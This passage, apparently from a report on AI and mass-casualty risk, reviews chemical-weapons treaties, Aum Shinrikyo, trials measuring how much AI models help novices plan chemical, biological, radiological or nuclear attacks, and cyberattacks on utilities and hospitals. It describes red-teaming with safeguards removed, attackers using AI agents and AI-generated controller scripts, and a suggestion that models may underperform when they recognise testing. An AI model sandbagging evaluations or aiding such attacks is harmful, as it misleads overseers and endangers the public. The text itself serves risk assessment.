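The Convention bans more than the chemicals on its schedules. Chlorine is on none of them, but using it to kill people is still illegal. Members declare plants that handle more than a set amount of a scheduled chemical, along with many other chemical plants, and the OPCW inspects about 240 industrial sites a year. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, but none ever has.

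The Convention's biggest success is the destruction of old stockpiles. Eight members together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. On July 7, 2023, OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last declared munition, at a plant in Kentucky. A US government editorial published by VOA quotes the OPCW as saying that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The statement covers only weapons that governments had admitted to having.

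Syria did not declare all of its chemical weapons when it joined the Convention in 2013, after the Ghouta attack, under threat of American air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its government went on using chemical weapons, including the sarin that killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Inspectors suspected for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could prove little until Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government let them search. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026) reports that a team sent in May 2026 found hidden munitions, including rockets of the type used in the Ghouta attack.

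The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the hidden bombs in August, according to *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). In November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the United States has stopped funding the search for chemical weapons and their destruction.

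Assassins need so little of a chemical that inspecting industry does almost nothing to stop them. In February 2017, Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at an airport in Malaysia. In September 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on the schedules. Both survived, but a woman who came across the discarded poison died. The purpose rule already made the attack illegal, and members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019. These attacks were serious breaches of the Convention, but they provide little evidence about the risk of mass death.

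Against groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the most useful part of the Convention may be the requirement that members write its prohibitions into their criminal law. Police can then arrest people for making a chemical weapon before they use it.

### The Australia Group

Iraq bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment for its chemical weapons from Western companies, often legally. After United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons were being used against Iran, Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their rules. The Australia Group first met in 1985 and now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Its members require a licence to export anything on their shared lists of chemicals, equipment and biological materials. If one member refuses to license such an export, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting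 it.

The Australia Group has no treaty and no inspectors, and neither China nor Russia is a member. Its export controls make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, as those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do, but chemicals have far more suppliers than enrichment equipment does. Export controls also do little to stop people from buying chemicals within their own country. Aum Shinrikyo had little difficulty getting materials through front companies it set up.

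### Availability and practical barriers

The history of chemical weapons is good evidence against the claim that a dangerous technology will cause frequent mass killing once many people can get it. In the model of expected deaths, N (the number of people with access) can be large without making the total large. Very few people want to kill strangers in great numbers, and those who do usually choose guns or bombs. The few chemical attacks that groups have carried out killed far fewer people than the attackers had hoped.

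But the evidence comes from a world in which chemical attacks were difficult for practical reasons, and those difficulties could shrink. Some had little to do with knowledge, since better advice wouldn't have changed the wind in Matsumoto or made Asahara listen to his engineers. Others arose because the cult lacked expertise and couldn't get more without letting outsiders into the secret. An expert adviser who was always available and never talked to the police might have helped a good deal, and experiments can test whether an AI model could fill that role.

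There are also very few cases, which is why NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the cult as a key piece of evidence on biological terrorism. Danzig and colleagues compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. They think the Tokyo attack would have killed more people if the cult had kept its purer sarin or had spread the sarin it used more effectively, but they don't estimate how many more. Ten times the actual toll would be 130 or 140 deaths. To kill 1,000, the cult would have needed to solve several of its problems at once.

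## Testing whether AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

Researchers have run experiments since 2023 to test whether AI models could supply the kind of expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. They have found large effects on written tasks and small or uncertain effects in the laboratory.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it, so a model that explains something dangerous provides no uplift if the user could have found the same explanation just as easily in a library.

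The cheapest method is a knowledge test. Researchers ask a model questions about a subject such as virology and compare its score with that of human experts. They can repeat the test whenever a new model appears, but it measures only how well the model answers questions. An attacker also has to ask the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong and do the physical work.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate its answers. They often use a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists can judge a whole plan and spot an error that would ruin it. But they know how to steer the model, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice would achieve. Usually nobody attempts the same task without the model, so these tests rarely show how much it helped.

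Controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift, because they compare participants who work with a model to participants who work without one. Researchers can't let anyone carry out an attack, so participants either write plans or do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that these tasks differ so much between existing studies that their estimates of uplift should not be compared directly.

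The result of a trial also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. The developer of Beam, an open-weight model, ran a small biology trial and found no gain over a comparable open model. On that basis, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial". That may be right about Beam, but a series of such findings could miss a large cumulative change. If each of five successive models made novices 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small, even though novices would end up about 60% more likely to succeed than at the start.

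*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that models might also underperform when they recognise that they are being tested, and finds the evidence on biology across model generations ambiguous. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

The broadest trial so far, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with little training in the relevant science, and each wrote a plan on behalf of an imaginary attacker. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker was acting alone and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. One group had only a search engine, and a second had a pre-release frontier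 model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second.

Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. This rule is demanding, because a model that greatly helped people starting from scratch but did nothing for people revising a plan would not meet it.

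### Chemistry

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons dates from 2022, before ChatGPT. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, had a model that proposed new medicines and avoided toxic ones. As an experiment, they changed it to favor toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and some new ones. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article about biological weapons, put the 40,000 figure in its headline but reported that many scientists think existing measures are sufficient.

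Urbina and his colleagues made none of the molecules on their list, and the toxicity scores were predictions. To turn one into a weapon, an attacker would still have to find a way to make it, get the ingredients, produce enough of it, keep it from breaking down and spread it among people. Aum Shinrikyo knew from the start which molecule it wanted, and nearly all its problems came after that.

New molecules also do little to make mass death more likely, because known nerve agents are already lethal in tiny amounts. New molecules matter more for controls, because a substance that isn't on the lists of known chemicals could escape notice, as Novichok did. Using it as a weapon would still be illegal.

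The OPCW has acknowledged that AI could make toxic chemicals easier to design or produce, and has looked at how its own experts might use AI to detect them. It held a global conference on AI and the Convention in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2024, and its scientific advisers have set up a working group on the subject. Treating AI as both a danger and a possible help is reasonable for an organisation whose inspectors check factories and stockpiles, because an attacker with an AI model would still need these in some form.

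Language models do very well on tests of chemistry knowledge. All the frontier models that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested scored well above the human expert baseline of about 43% on questions related to chemical weapons. The report concludes that this lowers barriers for attackers, but a knowledge test alone can't show that. The Beam report, which also used a multiple-choice chemistry test, says that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate the ability to make or use a chemical weapon.

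The Amazon trial supports the more cautious reading. The specialists judged the model's instruction equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical plans it had helped with, the highest share in any of the four categories. Yet the plans were no better technically than those of people with a search engine. The model helped people revise the non-scientific parts of their plans, but not enough to count as material uplift. Perhaps the search engine supplied the same chemistry, or perhaps novices couldn't use what the model told them. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, and this matters because better models might well increase the uplift in the second case but not in the first.

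Red-teaming in chemistry has involved very few people. In September 2026 Anthropic published findings from its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, some of which were run without safeguards. Two chemistry experts thought the model's help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third scored it zero, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches. MCNAIR objected in an independent review that a judgement about catastrophic risk should not depend so heavily on a few people. The objection is fair, particularly since one of the three disagreed sharply with the others.

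### Biology

Early trials in biology found little evidence that AI helped. Gupta and colleagues describe one that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran with language models from the summer of 2023. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a large effect.

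Two trials published in February 2026 gave very different results, although they used models of the same generation. In the first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts working without them on three of the four tests with expert scores.

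The models often did even better working alone, so the novices were evidently getting less out of them than they could have. People who learn to use the models well might gain more. The trial had weaknesses, though. Only ten people did most of the written tests, and a few of them found some of the questions posted online.

The second trial took place in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The models' safety filters were turned off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus from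 its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so, so the models made no detectable difference. In a survey, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

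With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 40% of the people with models to finish, and 19% of the others. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds about two times in three. Other measures favoured the people with models. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others. They also got further in 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

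Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for 2025 models.

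A modest benefit at each step could still produce a large benefit overall. In the earlier example of an attack with five steps and an even chance at each, the group succeeded about 3% of the time. If a model made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance per step would rise to 70% and the overall chance to about 17%, more than five times as high as before. The trial shows no sign of such compounding, since the estimated benefit for the core tasks combined was about 1.3 times, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

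Researchers disagree about what held the novices back. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which would mean that better advice helps only up to a point. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice from the models also held them back. Their team, from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing anything by hand. The original study found that 56 participants with access to models had asked for the right pieces. The new analysis found that only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) completed the task.

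If all 60 people who asked for materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as actually did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been clumsier in the lab. And 17 of the 29 who chose correctly still failed. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The bad-advice explanation is more worrying, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, which makes the null result partly out of date already.

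Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also SecureBio scientists, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor defence because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices working without AI models kept cells alive, which the planners had expected to be hard. But only about one in 17 participants completed the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the materials already in stock. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials, as well as a dangerous pathogen and a way to spread it.

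### What the developers have concluded

Developers have been more willing to assume that models help than the trial results would suggest. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

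Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 is a CB-1 model, but treats it as one as a precaution. The model passed the company's bar on two long virology tasks and scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts average 0.22. OpenAI likewise treated its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk. These ratings trigger safeguards but don't establish that a novice could build a weapon. If a company delayed safeguards until a trial proved that its model helps people make weapons, it might release a dangerous model in the meantime.

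The higher level, CB-2, concerns a more capable attacker. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saved them significant time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The model also tended to be too optimistic about its own plans until somebody challenged it, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses, errors that novices are the least able to catch.

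Another exercise for Mythos 5.1 suggests, by contrast, that a model can largely make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least on paper. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. However, no team did the exercise without a model, so nobody knows how close the scores would have been without one.

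OpenAI found similar limits in a newer model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats out of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They used short, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI has also begun to test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms, but has not yet decided what result would be cause for concern. If models learn to run automated laboratories well, novices' poor laboratory skills will matter much less.

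### Radiological and nuclear weapons

In the Amazon trial, the model provided material uplift only in the radiological category. Specialists thought radiological plans made with the model's help had at least a 21% chance, on average, of causing 100 casualties. The equivalent figures were 11% for chemical plans and 2.6% for biological ones. The researchers retrained the model and improved its filters before release, and found no material uplift when they repeated the test.

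This is a real warning about a category that gets little attention, but it concerns a smaller disaster. Radiological weapons tend to contaminate an area and frighten people rather than kill thousands, and "casualties" includes the injured as well as the dead. The percentages are also the specialists' opinions of written plans that nobody carried out.

In the nuclear part of the trial, participants played a smuggler with a budget of $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. The model didn't help them significantly. This result is useful because getting fissile material is the main obstacle for a non-state group. But the trial didn't involve building a bomb, so it leaves open how much a model could help with weapon design, which the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment managed without AI.

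| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, models from 2023 | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Internet only | About four times as accurate with models |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet only | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
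| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | Written CBRN plans | Search engine only | Material uplift for radiological plans only, removed before release |

### Who would use the help

The volunteers in all these trials meant no harm, and most were novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that the effect of a model depends on who is using it. Someone acting alone mainly gains information and help solving problems, but still has to do the work. An organised group can combine what it learns with its members' skills and equipment. States gain relatively less because they already have experts, but even a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

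The users who worry an AI developer may include experts. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases of concerning biology research that Anthropic said it had found among scientists using Claude. A scientist with a laboratory has already overcome many of the obstacles that stopped the novices in Massachusetts. We learn little about such users from trials with novices, even though helping the most skilled attackers may add the most to expected deaths.

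Terrorists' known uses of AI have been more ordinary. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington research institute, predicts that AI will matter most for propaganda, recruitment and everyday support. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and groups that need their attacks to succeed have good reason to keep using methods that work. According to the brief, the Islamic State's branch in Khorasan has used AI-generated newsreaders, and a group linked to al-Qaeda has offered workshops on making propaganda with AI. Broekaert and Clarke, who study jihadist groups, also point to propaganda and to chatbots that draw people into extremism.

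Better recruitment could raise the number of attempted attacks even if it didn't make them deadlier. But CSIS cautions that most propaganda fails and that few people who see it turn to violence.

Some attackers have also asked AI about weapons. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a rocket bomb. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cites a study that found the Nigerian extremist group Boko Haram was using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. He also mentions the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 after consulting ChatGPT.

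Brobst thinks AI companies are neglecting this danger. He compares the 2013 Boston bombing with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and attributes the difference in deaths largely to knowledge and planning. The comparison shows that more competent attackers can kill more people, but the Oklahoma City bombers learned what they needed from military training, manuals and a novel, long before AI could have helped them. If models make many small-scale attackers somewhat more competent, total deaths could rise considerably without any single attack killing close to 1,000 people.

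*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on October 15, 2026, starts by assuming that a major attack will happen. A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people imagine a failure and work backwards to its causes. Stephen Casper and three colleagues ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the attack. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

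The details of a real attack could prove the nine predictions wrong. This makes them better than most warnings about terrorism, which are too vague to be proved wrong. They can help a government decide which mistakes to avoid first. But the method assumes that an attack happens and predicts only how, so the predictions are not evidence of how likely an attack is. A "major" attack also need not kill 1,000 people.

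*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the risk into the rate of attempts, the chance of success and the severity, much as the model of expected deaths does. It says that AI help with planning will probably increase the first two, but that severity will probably stay limited because major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. It also says the danger could be much greater than it estimates, particularly in biology.

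### Where the danger of mass death lies

Most of the concern about mass casualties is about biological weapons, because some pathogens spread from person to person. An attacker with a chemical weapon has to deliver poison to every victim, so killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as much poison or a much better way of spreading it. An infection can kill people the attacker never came near. In the Amazon trial, the specialists judged biological plans only about a quarter as likely to succeed as chemical ones, so a biological attack would have to kill just over four times as many people to produce the same expected toll, and an epidemic could far exceed that.

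The evidence that AI makes a chemical, biological or nuclear attack more likely is incomplete but no longer negligible. Models now give novices expert-level written answers, but 2025 models gave them at most modest help in the laboratory. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of the same size with 2026 models. Until someone does, it is safest to treat the 2025 result as a lower bound on how much models can help a novice today.

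The history of chemical weapons shows obstacles that the trials leave out. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory and didn't ask them to work in secret, buy materials without attracting attention or spread anything. Aum Shinrikyo had trouble with several of these, including in its biological programme, so even if a model gave a group the laboratory skills it lacked, the group would still have many other problems to solve.

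The nuclear comparison is much less useful for judging biological risks. Advice alone can't produce a nuclear bomb, which requires material such as enriched uranium, but pathogens need no such material, and some occur in nature. The death toll at Hiroshima doesn't help estimate deaths in an epidemic, which depend on how the disease spreads, how often it kills and how quickly health services respond.

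## Estimating the deaths a cyberattack on infrastructure could cause

Malicious software can kill people only indirectly, through something like a machine they depend on or a hospital keeping them alive, whereas a nerve agent or pathogen acts directly on the body. Estimating the deaths from a cyberattack therefore requires following the harm through each step between the software and the deaths.

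### From intrusion to death

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. Many of them are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that can, for example, start a pump when the water in a tower runs low. A utility's office computers, which handle email and bills, are usually on a separate network, so a hacker who breaks into them may still be unable to control the pumps.

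| Link | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker gets into a network or a controller | Keeping controllers off the internet, strong passwords, software updates |
| Control | The equipment obeys the attacker's commands | Separate office and plant networks, the attacker's ignorance of the plant |
| Physical effect | Equipment stops or damages itself | Mechanical limits, independent safety systems, alert operators |
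| Failure of backups | Nothing can take over the work | Manual operation, spare generators, stored water and fuel |
| Loss of a vital service | People go without power, heat, water or care for long enough to suffer harm | Fast repairs, help from neighbouring utilities and hospitals |
| Deaths | Vulnerable people die before help arrives | Public warnings, shelters, checks on people who use medical equipment at home |

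Some attacks skip links in the chain. An attack on a hospital's records can delay treatment without damaging any machinery, and a toxic release from a chemical plant could kill people nearby before any service failed. But an attack that cuts off electricity or water normally has to succeed at every link to kill anyone. If it had a 50% chance at each of the six links, it would kill somebody less than 2% of the time. If an AI hacker were certain to succeed at two of them, gaining access and gaining control, this would rise to only about 6%.

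Those invented figures depend on the links being independent, which they often aren't. A town that can't afford to secure its controllers may also lack staff who can run the water plant by hand.

### What earlier attacks proved

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, and it hurt nobody. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it. Stuxnet showed that software can destroy machinery, but its makers knew the one plant they targeted in great detail.

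In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Both blackouts were shorter than many caused by storms. Ukraine may have recovered quickly because its staff were used to running the grid by hand, and a more automated grid could take longer to restore.

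The Triton malware came closer to causing sudden deaths. In 2017, hackers got into the safety system meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia before an explosion or toxic leak. They apparently made a mistake that caused the system to shut the plant down. The attack showed that somebody was willing to tamper with the last protection against a disaster. To cause one as deadly as the Bhopal accident, an attacker would also have to create dangerous conditions at a plant with many people living close by.

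In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world within hours. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and showed that one piece of software can disable thousands of organisations at the same time. The White House put the damage at $10 billion, ten times the monetary threshold in California's law, but there were no confirmed deaths.

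More recent attacks in Europe have also had real but limited effects. Newsday lists a hack that altered the flow of water from a Norwegian dam in April 2025 and a 2024 attack on a Danish water company that left some houses without water. In December 2025, hackers attacked Polish plants that supply heat to almost 500,000 customers. Losing heat in a Polish winter could kill people, but the government said its defences had held.

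### Deaths linked to cyberattacks

Most of the evidence on deaths comes from attacks using ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays a ransom. A report on attacks against hospitals (NPR, 2023) described the evidence of deaths as mostly anecdotal, but the evidence has since improved.

The best study is *Hacked to Pieces*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, three health researchers at the University of Minnesota. They identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and matched them to records from Medicare, the government insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals turn ambulances away during an attack, so the patients they admit may be healthier or sicker than usual. The researchers therefore looked mainly at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began.

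Compared with patients at other hospitals in the same state, about 8 more in every 1,000 of these patients died in hospital, a relative increase of 21%. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When McGlave and colleagues instead compared them with patients at hospitals attacked later, the increase was 12 in 1,000, or 36%. The 2026 journal version gives 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

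The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. The attacks may have hastened some deaths by only a few weeks, or chance may explain part of the result. But the increase was larger in the 31 attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the attacks were causing deaths.

Paubox, a company that sells secure email to hospitals, reports that an earlier version of the analysis estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. That is roughly one death for every two to four hospitals affected. At this rate, killing 1,000 Medicare patients would take simultaneous attacks on at least 2,400 of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals. If other patients are counted too, 1,000 deaths would take attacks on fewer hospitals, perhaps half as many.

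But the rate might not hold in an attack that large. McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, with no sign that more of their own patients died. Those hospitals would be under much more strain if they had been attacked too. Even during a smaller attack, on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association (2023).

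Tracing an individual death to an attack is harder. In September 2020, ransomware disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, and an ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died, and news organisations called it the first death from ransomware. Prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide. Two months later they concluded that she was so ill she would probably have died anyway, and that they couldn't show the delay had caused her death.

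An American case also ended without a clear answer. A family in Alabama sued a hospital over the death of a baby born there during a 2019 ransomware attack. SecureWorld (2024) reports that the hospital denied responsibility and settled out of court.

The strongest individual case followed the June 3, 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for hospitals in south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports that the attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital's NHS trust said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The trust also said that several factors had contributed, so the delay may not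 have been decisive (Infosecurity Magazine, *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*).

These cases make it reasonable to believe that cyberattacks have killed dozens of people, mostly one at a time. None of these attacks killed even 50 people, and nobody has shown that AI played a part in them.

### The attacks and warnings of 2026

On April 7, 2026, four American agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting operational technology at water systems and had disrupted some of them (EPA 2026). The war that had begun in February gave Iran a motive. The agencies updated the warning on July 22, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. By then the attackers were targeting controllers from more manufacturers. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks*, reports that they had also begun to copy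 the files that describe how a plant's controllers work, and sees this as possible preparation for a more precise attack.

Four days later, somebody attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers but kept operating by hand, and South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running, according to The Hacker News (2026). The state's technology agency stressed that an "impacted" system hadn't necessarily lost water service. By July 30, no community was still asking residents to change how they used drinking water, Fortune (2026) reports.

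The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports an intelligence assessment that Iran was likely responsible. A few days later, the newspaper (2026) reported that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion. It also described an FBI and EPA alert about tampering that had caused flooding and loss of water pressure at some utilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that hackers had locked operators out of their controllers. MeriTalk reports that this led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

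In late August, CISA published its first national count, reporting malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) describes these as utilities, but CISA's wording, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, refers to systems, and one utility can have several. CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which seems right for the country as a whole but less so for Braham.

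The same month, the Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed an incident but has not formally attributed it to anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the government described the plant as a small-scale generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk. Officials still briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect themselves, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

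On August 19, the US National Security Agency and its partners warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The announcement, NSA (2026), describes attackers doing reconnaissance and developing new capabilities, with targets that include energy, water and chemical plants. It says that successful attacks could lead to safety incidents and damaged equipment, but doesn't report that any attack had done so.

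The autumn warnings were about a different kind of attack, which hackers had begun carrying out with AI agents. These agents break a goal into steps, run hacking tools, read the results and choose what to do next. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. It adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws that companies were finding. The NCSC's press release *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

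Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least for now.

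On December 5, the FBI warned that campaigns of this type had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The FBI named no victims, but earlier that week CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents at government agencies and infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News noted in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) that CISA didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins.

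Two terms in the FBI's warning are easy to misread. The "SI" in "SI-enabled campaigns" stands for "super intelligence", a term that a presidential order requires agencies to use for ordinary AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). "Critical infrastructure" includes government and law enforcement, so an attack on it may mean stolen police files rather than a failed power station.

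### What AI contributed

None of these official statements or news reports mentions a death. The evidence about AI's role varies greatly between events.

| Event | Physical effect | AI's known part | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota water systems, July | One plant offline, others run by hand | None established | None |
| Water systems in other states, July | Flooding, low pressure and boil-water notices in some places | None established | None |
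| British power plant, July | Small generator offline for four days | None established | None |
| Siemens PLCs, August advisory | None described | Produced scripts for exploiting the controllers | None |
| Campaigns with AI agents, since August | None described | Automated much of the intrusion while people chose the targets | None |

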